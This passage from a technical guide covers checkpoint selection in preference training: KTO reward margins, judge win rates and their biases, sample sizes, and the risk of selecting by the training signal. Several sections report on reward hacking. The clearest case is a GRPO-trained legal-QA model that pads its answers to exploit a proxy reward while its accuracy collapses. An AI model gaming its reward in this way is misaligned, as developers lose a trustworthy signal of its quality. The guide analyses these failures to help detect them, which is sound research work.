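### Margins without pairs

Hugging Face's documentation, written when version 1.10.0 was the latest stable release, lists the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable responses and the margin between them. The rewards include $\beta$ but do not subtract $z_0$. The trainer also records the loss, the gradient norm and an entropy. It computes the entropy on the stored responses, so this metric may not reveal a collapse in what the policy generates.

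Unlike the company's DPO trainer, the KTO trainer does not list an accuracy metric. Accuracy is a share of response pairs, and there are no pairs if each prompt has only one response.

The margin still exists without pairs, but it mixes differences in response quality with differences between prompts. This is because the prompt-specific term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels within a DPO pair but not between different prompts.

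For example, suppose 80% of the desirable responses and 20% of the undesirable ones are about coding, and the rest are ordinary chat. Training makes every stored coding response 10 nats more likely and every stored chat response 10 nats less likely, regardless of quality. The average change is then +6 nats for desirable responses and −6 for undesirable ones, so the logged margin is 1.2 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Within either topic, the margin is zero, because the policy has learned only which topic is more often labeled desirable.

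The mix of labels affects the other curves too. If the average loss is 0.4 on desirable examples and 0.2 on undesirable ones, an evenly mixed dataset gives an overall loss of 0.30. If only 10% of the examples are desirable, the same model has a loss of 0.22, or 0.54 if the developer sets $\lambda_D$ to 9 to balance the two groups. A batch of 32 from that dataset contains only about three desirable examples, so the average reward is much noisier for desirable examples than for undesirable ones. A batch of mostly undesirable responses can also pull the estimate of $z_0$ towards zero, since training makes those responses less likely, sometimes even when they are paired with the wrong prompt.

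KTO can still work well on unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples for Llama 7B, raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and still got better results than with DPO on the full data. But developers comparing checkpoints should compute the margin on a fixed held-out set, preferably one with a desirable and an undesirable response to each prompt. If the KTO data came from preference pairs, they can hold out some intact pairs for this and use them to measure pairwise accuracy as well. Both measures would still have the weaknesses they have in DPO.

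### Stopping just before the loss converges

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same selection rule for DPO and KTO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on preference pairs from maths problems until the loss converged. To limit overoptimization, they then took the best-performing checkpoint from just before convergence.

The rule uses the loss only to narrow down the checkpoints, then chooses among them by performance, which is better than taking the checkpoint with the lowest loss. But Lee and colleagues don't specify which score measures performance or how many checkpoints count as "just before", so another team couldn't apply the rule exactly. They also don't compare it with other rules, and their results can't show whether it found a better checkpoint than the last one.

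For KTO, the search window is also questionable. Lee and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5, and their models could write up to roughly 8,000 tokens. In a 4,000-token solution, a shift of 8 nats is only 0.002 nats per token. The loss could therefore level off after a very small change to the policy, for reasons largely unrelated to answer quality. If quality peaked much earlier, as in the loosely constrained DPO runs that Rafailov and colleagues measured, a search near convergence would miss the peak.

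The rule has had little testing with KTO. DPO did consistently better in preliminary evaluations, so Lee and colleagues used only DPO for the later experiments. That comparison may have put KTO at a disadvantage, because both methods used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and the KTO paper found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO.

### A steadily rising margin

A rising reward margin doesn't by itself show that the model is generating better responses, because the margin covers only stored responses. On its page, Hugging Face says that a rising margin does mean this, and tells users to check progress on the reward graph.

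In *STEVE*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate a Windows computer. GPT-4o compared the screen before and after each action and labelled the action good or bad, and the model then trained on these labels with KTO. KTO suited the task because two attempts rarely pass through the same screens, which makes pairs hard to collect. The reward margin rose steadily during training, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that the model was getting consistently better at distinguishing desired from undesired actions in the collected attempts.

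This reading is reasonable, but good and bad actions may come from different kinds of screen, so some of the margin could reflect the screens. The margin also depends on GPT-4o's labels. These matched human annotators' labels on 92.3% of the good actions in the first seven steps of a task, but became less reliable in later steps.

The evidence that the agent itself improved comes from running it on tasks. The KTO model succeeded on 14.2% of the 154 tasks in WinAgentArena (about 22), compared with 7.1% (about 11) for the SFT model. Lu and colleagues also collected new attempts and retrained over three rounds. Success rates rose each round, reaching 46% on file management tasks.

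These results show that KTO training helped, but not that success follows the margin within a run, because Lu and colleagues tested the model after each round and not at several points along the margin curve. The researchers also don't report choosing a checkpoint by its margin. A developer could reasonably use a rising margin as a sign that training is working, and a margin that is flat from the start as a reason to look for a bug, but would still need task results to choose between two checkpoints.

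### Does KTO overoptimise?

Measurements of KTO checkpoints against an independent judge are hard to find. Rafailov and colleagues made comparable measurements for DPO, IPO and SLiC, but not for KTO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes alignment algorithms of this kind as still prone to overoptimization, but this is a general claim, not a measurement of KTO.

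Saturation may protect KTO, since each example stops changing the policy once the policy has learned it. Results from the KTO paper give this some support. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed saturation by replacing $\sigma$ with a linear function, the BBH score fell from 52.6 to 6.1, far below the SFT model's 46.3. When they skipped SFT, KTO also kept responses at roughly the same length, whereas DPO made them much longer.

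SLiC's loss is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1, a sharper cut-off than KTO's, but SLiC still overoptimised about as much as DPO. KTO's cut-off may therefore not limit overoptimisation either, because stopping updates from examples the policy has learned doesn't control what happens to responses outside the dataset.

A KTO run can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. After one epoch on a general preference dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.4% to 12.5%, and its GSM8K score rose from 39.0 to 53.5. Its score on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, fell from 36.3 to 31.2. These figures compare only the start and end of training, so they aren't evidence of overoptimization, but nothing in the KTO log would have shown the drop in the TydiQA score.

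Until someone measures win rates throughout a set of KTO runs, it is safest to assume that the win rate can peak early, as it does in DPO, while the loss is still falling and the reward margin is still rising.

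## Judge win rates against a baseline

The win rate is the most useful of the three signals for ranking the checkpoints that pass the stability tests, but it is noisy and partly reflects the judge's preferences. A few hundred prompts are enough to show that preference training helped or that a checkpoint has become much worse, but usually not enough to separate two checkpoints that differ by 3 points.

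### Measuring a win rate

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble what users will ask, and give every checkpoint the same ones.
2. Fix the decoding settings, such as the maximum length and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), at the values planned for the release.
3. Generate a response to each prompt from the checkpoint and from the baseline. The baseline's responses can be stored and reused for every checkpoint.
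4. Show the judge the prompt and both responses, and ask which response is better. Then ask again with the responses in the opposite order.
5. Score each verdict as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and average the two verdicts.
6. Average these scores over all the prompts.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes this reasoning before evaluation so that the score depends only on the answer.

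Step 4 deals with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response in a particular position. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 20% of prompts, regardless of quality. If the checkpoint's response always comes second, a checkpoint as good as the baseline gets a win rate of 40%. Judging each pair in both orders brings the win rate back to 50%, because the contradictory verdicts on those prompts average to a tie.

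Randomising the order for each prompt takes half as many judge calls as judging every pair in both orders. It also removes the position bias on average, but adds some noise. Neither method recovers the information lost on prompts where position determines the verdict, so a checkpoint that would win 60% of comparisons under an unbiased judge wins 58% under this judge.

The developer has to treat ties the same way for every checkpoint. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win, 57% if the developer drops them, and 40% if they count as losses.

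### Choosing the baseline

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model | Did preference training improve the model? | If every checkpoint wins easily, there is little room for differences between them |
| Reference answers | How does the checkpoint compare with a fixed standard? | The result depends on who wrote the answers |
| The current release | Would users get better responses after the switch? | A first release has nothing to compare with |
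| Another run at the same step | Which training method is ahead after equal training? | The baseline changes from step to step |

The current release is usually the most relevant baseline for a release decision, but for ranking checkpoints it matters more that the baseline stays fixed. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares each epoch of its own training method with the instruction-tuned starting model. For a model with 135 million parameters, the win rate, averaged over several values of $\beta$, rose from 47.7% after one epoch to 67.3% after five. Because the baseline didn't change, the rise means that the judge preferred the later checkpoints' responses more often.

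Win rates against different starting models aren't comparable. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes PPO runs from two Llama models and compares each policy with its own starting model. One starting model had gone through only SFT, while the other had already gone through DPO and reinforcement learning, so a 60% win rate over the second would probably be harder to achieve.

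A good model can have a low win rate against reference answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared models with the SFT target answers, many of them written by people. In their first comparison of alignment methods, only some of the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters reached 50%. A win rate of 45% against such answers doesn't show that preference training failed. To find out, a developer would check whether the SFT model scores lower against the same answers.

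Comparing two runs at the same step is useful for research on training methods. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to test a variant of GRPO that keeps only the ranking of rewards within each group of responses. The rewards came from learned reward models, so these runs are closer to ordinary preference training than the GRPO runs with automatically checked answers. GPT-5 judged pairs of responses, one from each method at the same training step, presented in random order.

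With an 8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR summaries, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons at all eight steps and three temperatures. On a chat dataset, its win rate ranged from 46% to 59%, and 5 of the 24 results were below 50%. Choi and colleagues conclude that GOPO's policy is guaranteed to at least tie no matter when training stops. The chat results are too mixed to support a guarantee, although sampling noise may explain the results below 50%.

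These win rates can't be used to identify the best step, because each one compares GOPO with GRPO at the same step and both policies change during training. In the chat run at a temperature of 0.5, GOPO's win rate rose from 47% at step 150 to 55% at step 175. GOPO may have improved, or GRPO may have got worse. Comparing checkpoints from different steps is more informative. On TL;DR, GOPO's checkpoint from step 100 won 52% of comparisons with GRPO's final checkpoint, which suggests that GOPO reached similar quality in about half the steps.

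Models trained for the same number of steps can also drift from the reference model by different amounts. In the GOPO paper's theoretical analysis, with eight responses per prompt, the average squared size of the random part of the gradient is about 1.7 times GRPO's. GOPO's KL divergence also grew faster, so a comparison at equal KL could give a different result.

### Standard error and sample size

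For a win rate $w$ measured on $n$ prompts without ties, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 prompts, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 805. Ties make it slightly smaller.

In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented an open-source training library and used it to train Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO. GPT-4 compared each model with the SFT model on 160 prompts. The win rate was 63.5% for PPO and 60.1% for DPO, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. The 3.4-point difference is smaller than either standard error, so it is too small to read much into.

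Both models clearly beat the SFT model, since their win rates are 3.5 and 2.6 standard errors above 50%. Hu and colleagues also conclude that PPO did better than DPO. But the gap is only 3.5 points, or between five and six prompts out of 160, and its standard error would be 5.4 points if the two results were independent.

The results aren't fully independent, because both models answered the same prompts, and this usually helps. Some prompts are easy for any trained model to win and others are hard. When two checkpoints answer different prompts, one of them may get an easier set by chance. When they answer the same prompts, that source of noise cancels out, and only the prompts on which their results differ affect the gap. If $d$ is the share of prompts on which one checkpoint beats the baseline and the other loses to it, the standard error of the gap is approximately

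$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The gap between PPO and DPO would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models had the same result on about 95% of the prompts. That is unlikely for models trained with different methods, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

The next table shows how many prompts a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two checkpoints, using the same 5% level. It assumes win rates near 50% and no ties.

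| Share of prompts with different results | Standard error of the gap with 500 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as if the results were independent) | 3.2 points | about 4,350 |
| 25% | 2.2 points | about 2,170 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | about 860 |

Neighbouring checkpoints often produce similar responses, so their results may differ on fewer prompts than the results of checkpoints from separate runs. A developer can measure $d$ on the first few hundred prompts and then decide how many more to use. To do this, the developer needs to save the verdict on each prompt, because $d$ can't be calculated from the overall win rates. If $d$ is 25%, the smallest difference a developer can reliably detect with 805 prompts is about 5 points.

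Judging two checkpoints directly against each other can be more sensitive than judging each against a baseline. If both beat the baseline on a prompt, both get a win, even if one response is better than the other. But twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, so a common baseline is more practical until only a few candidates remain.

Human votes have the same sample-size problem. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each on preferences from a different reward model. They then collected 12,190 votes on the models through Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The 95% intervals still extended about 10 points on either side of each model's score. The top two models were 7 points apart, which gives the better one an expected win rate of only about 51%. Even the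 best and worst models were only 44 points apart, which gives the best an expected win rate of about 56% against the worst.

### Selecting by win rate or by validation loss

The clearest example of selection by win rate comes from a supervised run. In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on 4,000 synthetic instruction-answer pairs for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They had every checkpoint respond to 100 held-out instructions and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare these responses with its own. They chose the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length.

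This rule chose epoch 11, which scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. Choosing the lowest validation loss would have selected epoch 2, which scored only 16.5%. The table shows five of the 15 checkpoints:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Length-controlled win rate, 100 held-out prompts | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
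| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Validation loss measures how well the model predicts the exact words of the held-out answers. A model can get worse at this while its own answers improve, because a question can have many good answers. In offline runs, the DPO and KTO losses have a similar weakness.

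Selecting by held-out win rate gave a much better checkpoint than selecting by loss, but simply taking the final checkpoint would have done slightly better. The final checkpoint had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, about 1 point above the chosen one. The 100 held-out prompts were enough to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, but almost useless for ranking the late ones. From epoch 7 onwards, the correlation between the held-out and AlpacaEval win rates is only about 0.1. Between epochs 10 and 11, the held-out win rate jumped by 13 points while the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 1. The choice among these nine late checkpoints mattered little, because they all scored between 28.1% and 30.8% on AlpacaEval.

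The whole selection took 1,500 comparisons, slightly fewer than evaluating two checkpoints on the full AlpacaEval set would take. A developer with this budget could save checkpoints less often and evaluate each one on more prompts.

### Length bias and length control

Judges' preference for longer responses can distort a raw win rate. For example, Kaur and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca instructions with the longest answers and another on 1,000 of their own examples, with GPT-4-Turbo writing the answers in both cases. The first model had the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 35.2% to 33.9%. After length control, the first model's win rate fell to 19.6% and the second's to 27.5%.

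Length control estimates what the win rate would be if the checkpoint's responses were as long as the baseline's. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, the official method fits a logistic regression that separates the effects of quality and length, then sets the length difference to zero. In a simplified form, the regression is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $a$ is the checkpoint's advantage at equal length, and $b$ is the effect of length on the verdict. Suppose the regression gives $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, and the checkpoint's responses are all one unit longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%. With $\Delta$ set to zero, it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

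The adjustment is accurate only if the regression estimates the effect of length well. If nearly all the checkpoint's responses are much longer than the baseline's, there are few comparisons at equal length, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With only 100 prompts, $b$ is also uncertain. At epoch 11 of the Mistral run, length control reduced the held-out win rate from 82.3% to 52.8%, so a small error in the estimated effect of length could change the result by several points.

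The regression also doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If longer responses win because they contain more correct information, $b$ includes that benefit, and length control removes it. Both the raw and length-controlled win rates are therefore worth reporting, along with the average length. If a checkpoint improves only on the raw win rate, someone should read the extra text to see whether it adds useful detail.

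Shorter responses don't always score well after the length adjustment. Kaur and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in a training set with one-paragraph answers. The model's average response on AlpacaEval shrank from 2,817 to 1,746 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 31.6% to 23.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether the shorter answers were less useful or the adjustment failed to remove all of the judge's preference for length.

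Length control adjusts the overall win rate but leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of variation in one judge's verdicts, points out that a judge whose verdicts change between repeated comparisons is just as inconsistent after length control. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that the adjustment works at the level of a whole model, so it can reduce length bias in a ranking of models but doesn't show which of two responses to a particular prompt is better. Developers who want to inspect the individual comparisons a checkpoint lost still have to read them with the judge's bias in mind.

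### How far judges agree with people

The strength of a result can depend on whether people or a language model judge it. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with KTO and DPO and compared both models' outputs with the SFT targets. Paid annotators made 214 comparisons for each model, skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding. The ranges below are 90% confidence intervals.

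| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate | Gap | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 10.8 points | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 5.2 points | No |

Although the annotators preferred KTO, a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have had no clear reason to choose it, because the gap GPT-4 found was only half as large. GPT-4's narrower intervals imply about 470 comparisons for each model, more than the annotators made, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the difference.

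However, GPT-4 and the annotators both put KTO first, and the table doesn't prove that they disagreed about the size of its advantage. The two gaps differ by 5.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 5.7 points if the measurements are independent. The difference could therefore easily be chance, even if one gap is significant and the other isn't.

Agreement on individual prompts is more worrying. GPT-4 chose the same response as the annotator 68.7% of the time for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. But GPT-4 and the annotator each favoured the trained models more often than not, so their verdicts would have matched by chance about 57% of the time for KTO and 52% for DPO. The lower agreement for DPO therefore doesn't mean GPT-4 judged DPO's responses less reliably.

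Frick and colleagues found similar agreement in a much larger sample of 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models. Excluding ties, the better language-model judges agreed with people on about 65% to 69% of comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, so a judge with 68% agreement may be nearly as reliable as another person, though the two studies used different tasks.

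Random errors matter less when developers average over many prompts. In the same test, the combined ranking from several judges correlated at 0.965 with the human ranking of the 20 models. But those models came from different companies and varied widely in quality. Checkpoints from one run are much closer in quality, and random errors make the gaps between them look smaller. If a judge is right on two thirds of prompts and its errors are equally likely either way, a true win rate of 60% appears as about 53%. A true 3-point difference between checkpoints shrinks to 1 point, and detecting it takes about nine times as many prompts.

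Another test by Frick and colleagues is closer to checkpoint selection, because both responses in each pair came from the same model. One answer was correct and the other wrong, according to automatic checks on maths, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Guessing would pick the correct answer 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 68% of the time with the judging instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, but only 59% with those from AlpacaEval. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 63% and 56%. Changing the judge's instructions during a run can therefore change the win rate even if the checkpoint stays the same.

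These human comparisons date from 2024, so they don't show how closely newer judges such as GPT-5 agree with people. Olmo's developers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4.1 as the AlpacaEval judge to make the evaluation more reliable and cut its cost by about 90%. A newer judge may well be better, but its win rates aren't comparable with the old one's, so if the judge changes during a project, the developer has to rescore the earlier checkpoints.

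### Style bias and differences between judges

Judges can also reward confident wording, headings, lists or a lively tone, and controlling for length doesn't remove these preferences. Some of these preferences are legitimate. *Olmo 3* notes that most people enjoy answers with some flair, and that there are few other ways to test how well a model chats. Style becomes a problem when it outweighs correctness.

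The judge's instructions can make this worse. In the GOPO experiments, GPT-5 picked a winner on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on most of them won the comparison. Complexity included vocabulary and sentence structure. A response could therefore win three to two despite losing on both helpfulness and correctness. For most releases, it would make more sense to have the judge decide on correctness first and consider style only when both answers are acceptable.

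Using a second judge is a simple way to check whether a result depends on one judge's tastes. Kaur and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus repeat GPT-4-Turbo's AlpacaEval comparisons for three versions of Mistral 7B, trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples:

| Training examples | Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4-Turbo | Length-controlled win rate, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.5% | 38.5% |
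| 2,000 | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 29.8% | 44.2% |

They conclude that changing the judge generally preserves the ranking. This holds for the large differences in their results, since both judges placed all three versions well above Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. But GPT-4-Turbo ranked the version trained on 2,000 examples first of the three, and Claude ranked it last. Checkpoint selection usually involves small differences like these. Even when two judges agree, they may share a bias, particularly if one of them also supplied the training labels.

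The most recent evidence shows that the disagreement can be much larger. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ranks DPO configurations of Llama models using four automatic chat evaluations. For models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the rankings from every pair of evaluations were positively correlated. At 8 billion parameters, the average correlation was only 0.32. Without AlpacaEval it rose to 0.92, so AlpacaEval's correlation with the other three averaged about −0.3. A developer using AlpacaEval alone could have chosen a configuration that the other evaluations ranked near the bottom.

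One possible reason is that this version of AlpacaEval takes the verdict from the probabilities of two label tokens, without asking the judge to explain its choice. The experiment doesn't establish which evaluation was right, and it compared training configurations, not checkpoints from one run. Three evaluations that agree could also share a bias. When two judges disagree this strongly, human comparisons on a sample of the prompts are a better next step than averaging the two win rates.

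### Bad answers and lost abilities

A win rate measures how often a checkpoint wins but not how badly it loses, so a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one both count as one loss. Kaur and colleagues warn that even a model that wins half its comparisons with a frontier model may give unsuitable responses too often for real use. WildBench, another chat benchmark, partly addresses this by distinguishing narrow wins and losses from large ones.

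A model with a higher win rate can also perform worse on other benchmarks, as happened in the KTO run whose TydiQA score fell. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, a DPO model trained with a $\beta$ of 0.01 had the highest single win rate, but its average score on a set of standard benchmarks was 1.5% lower than the score for the paper's own method.

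## Choosing with the signal that training optimised

Many developers choose the checkpoint that scores highest on the training reward over held-out prompts. This can reveal that a policy has memorised its training prompts, but not that the reward is flawed. To detect such a flaw, the developer needs a selection measure whose errors differ from those of the training signal.

### What new prompts can reveal

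Suppose a reward model scores quality correctly but adds a bonus for confident conclusions, whether or not they are justified. A PPO run against it leaves three checkpoints, with these invented scores:

| Checkpoint | True quality | Unearned bonus | Proxy reward on new prompts | Proxy reward on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
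| Late | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The middle checkpoint is the best, but the late one has the highest proxy reward on both sets of prompts. A larger selection set would only make the wrong choice look more certain. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average falls from 0.2 with 100 prompts to 0.02 with 10,000.

Now suppose the late checkpoint had reached 2.8 on the training prompts by memorising good answers to them. Its reward on new prompts might then be only 1.5, and the middle checkpoint would rank first. This memorisation is overfitting, and it produces a gap between the two reward columns that exploiting the metric does not.

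A judge can share part of the reward model's bias and still choose the right checkpoint. Between the middle and late checkpoints, quality falls by 0.4 and the unearned bonus rises by 0.9. If a judge gives a share $s$ of that bonus, its score changes by $-0.4 + 0.9s$, which is negative when $s$ is below about 0.44. A judge with a third of the reward model's bias would therefore pick the middle checkpoint.

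An error in the proxy reward distorts the choice of checkpoint only if it favours some checkpoints over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which ranks every response correctly. Choosing by reward can therefore work early in a PPO run, while proxy reward and quality still rise together.

### Selectors in order of shared error

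The table lists common selectors, starting with the one that shares the most error with training.

| Selector | What it shares with training | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward model on training prompts | The prompts and all of the reward model's errors | Whether the optimiser is working |
| The same reward model on new prompts | All of the reward model's errors | Memorised prompts |
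| Another reward model trained on the same preferences | Biases in the preferences, and often a pretrained model | Errors specific to one reward model |
| A judge that labelled the training data | The judge's own biases | Errors the reward model made in learning from the labels |
| An unrelated judge | Biases common to many language models, such as a preference for length | Biases of whoever labelled the data |
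| People | Their tastes, if they also supplied the preferences | Faults that language models tend to miss |
| Checkable outcomes | Little, unless training rewarded the same check | Wrong answers and failed tasks, however good they look |

For offline DPO and KTO, the implicit reward on training data and on held-out data replaces the reward model in the top two rows.

The order is only a rough guide. In on-policy DPO, a judge that labels the policy's responses during training is the training signal, so it belongs near the top. A selector can also be independent but inaccurate. For example, a weak judge from an unrelated company may share few errors with the reward model but still be too unreliable to rank similar checkpoints.

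### Choosing by reward model score

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues chose the SFT models for InstructGPT by reward model score on the validation set, because they found that it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. They trained for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to get worse after the first epoch, but further training improved both the reward model score and human ratings.

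This was a sensible choice because SFT had not trained the models to raise the reward model's score, so the score was a separate check. Ouyang and colleagues used the same rule for two comparison models fine-tuned on the public datasets FLAN and T0. Once PPO trains a policy against the reward model, the score is no longer a separate check, so InstructGPT is a poor precedent for choosing PPO checkpoints this way.

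In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) saved a PPO checkpoint every 200 steps and chose the one with the highest validation reward to try to limit overoptimisation. The rule can't reliably do this if the validation reward comes from the reward model used in training, because it then favours overoptimised checkpoints. It does help avoid a checkpoint that has memorised its training prompts or one saved after the reward collapses late in the run. It also takes little compute, and a developer can set the rule before the run starts.

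*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces a training method called AdvPO and selects checkpoints that have high validation reward, provided the uncertainty of that reward hasn't risen continuously. Growing uncertainty suggests that the policy is moving towards text the reward model can't score reliably. But the ordinary PPO runs in the comparison used the highest validation reward alone, so some of AdvPO's advantage could come from the better selection rule.

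The same rule can also be risky on one task and fairly safe on another. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) selects by average reward on validation prompts for both chat and coding. The chat reward comes from a learned reward model and the coding reward from running the program against tests, so a high score is much better evidence of quality for code than for chat.

The last stage of its selection also uses a length-controlled reward. It first keeps the checkpoints whose reward is within a 98% confidence interval of the best, then narrows these to the ones within an 80% interval of the best length-controlled reward, and finally selects the remaining checkpoint with the highest reward. This reduces the effect of length bias, but a checkpoint can still benefit from any other error in the reward model.

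*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, which uses preference optimisation without a reward model, similarly selects checkpoints on held-out pairs. It trains on several data sources in turn and selects a checkpoint after each one. That checkpoint becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next source, so a bad choice affects every later stage.

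### A self-graded selection rule

*PragReST* states openly that it selects checkpoints by its own training reward, though it uses only the part for correctness and leaves out the part for format. The selection set has up to 100 new questions for each of six kinds of implied meaning. Each checkpoint answers every question once, and the most accurate checkpoint is selected.

The project had good reasons to use this rule. Fixing it in advance prevented anyone from picking a checkpoint by hand and kept the four test benchmarks out of the choice. The score also measures correct answers, which is what the project wanted to improve.

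The weak point is the judge, an untuned copy of the model in training. The same model wrote the questions and reference answers and filtered out the poor ones. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80. Their precision and recall figures imply that the judge accepted 50 answers, 11 of which the researchers considered wrong. If training makes wrong answers that the judge accepts more common, the training reward and the selection score both rise. The researchers set the acceptance threshold before the main experiments, so the review doesn't show how accurate the judge was on answers from late checkpoints.

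*PragReST* breaks ties in favour of the later step, calling it the more conservative choice because that checkpoint has received more of the training signal. If the reward is flawed, the earlier step would be safer, since the later one has had more time to exploit the flaw.

Any exploitation of the training signal appears to have been limited, judging by the benchmarks. On PragMega, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers, the selected 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 80.5%, compared with 73.4% for the instruction-tuned model it started from. It is unclear whether the run contained a better checkpoint, because there are no results for checkpoints chosen by another rule.

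### Falling accuracy under a rising proxy

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) measured a case in which the proxy and the true goal moved in opposite directions. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a hand-made formula that counted case citations, legal jargon and total words but ignored whether the answer was right, a cruder flaw than most learned reward models have.

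They evaluated three checkpoints from the first tenth of the run on 84 held-out cases:

| Step | Proxy reward | Correct answers out of 84 | Accuracy | Surface-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

Choosing by proxy reward would have selected step 45, the least accurate of the three. The early decline was 14 answers in a single training run, or about 2.2 standard errors if the results were independent, so it is not conclusive by itself. But by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, while the proxy reward averaged about 1.0 over the second half of the run.

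The proxy rewards in the table come from training batches. Rewards on new prompts would probably have ranked early and late checkpoints the same way, because the features that earned reward also increased on the held-out cases. By the end of training, responses to those cases were 87 words longer on average and contained more citations and jargon.

Most of the final collapse came from missing answers. Longer responses tended to earn higher rewards, and responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit. The answer was supposed to be on the last line, so the limit often cut it off. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had one, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, so the model may not have become worse at legal reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk don't report the share of readable answers at steps 15 to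 45, so the early decline could have another cause.

Even a checkable outcome can mislead if the scoring is wrong. Alongside accuracy, Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, this score would have averaged 0.10 before training (0.500 correct minus 0.400 wrong) and about 0.04 afterwards (0.072 minus 0.037). It changed little because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones, so someone who selected checkpoints by this score could have missed a 43-point drop in accuracy.

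A second metric adds little protection against reward hacking when it measures the same features as the first. The surface-style score in the table was meant to help detect reward hacking, but it used the same three features as the proxy and depended mostly on length. It therefore rose to about 0.98 for nearly every response and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Another reward model

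A second reward model can catch some errors of the first, but the two often share both a pretrained model and training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, for a total of 25 reward models per size for each task.

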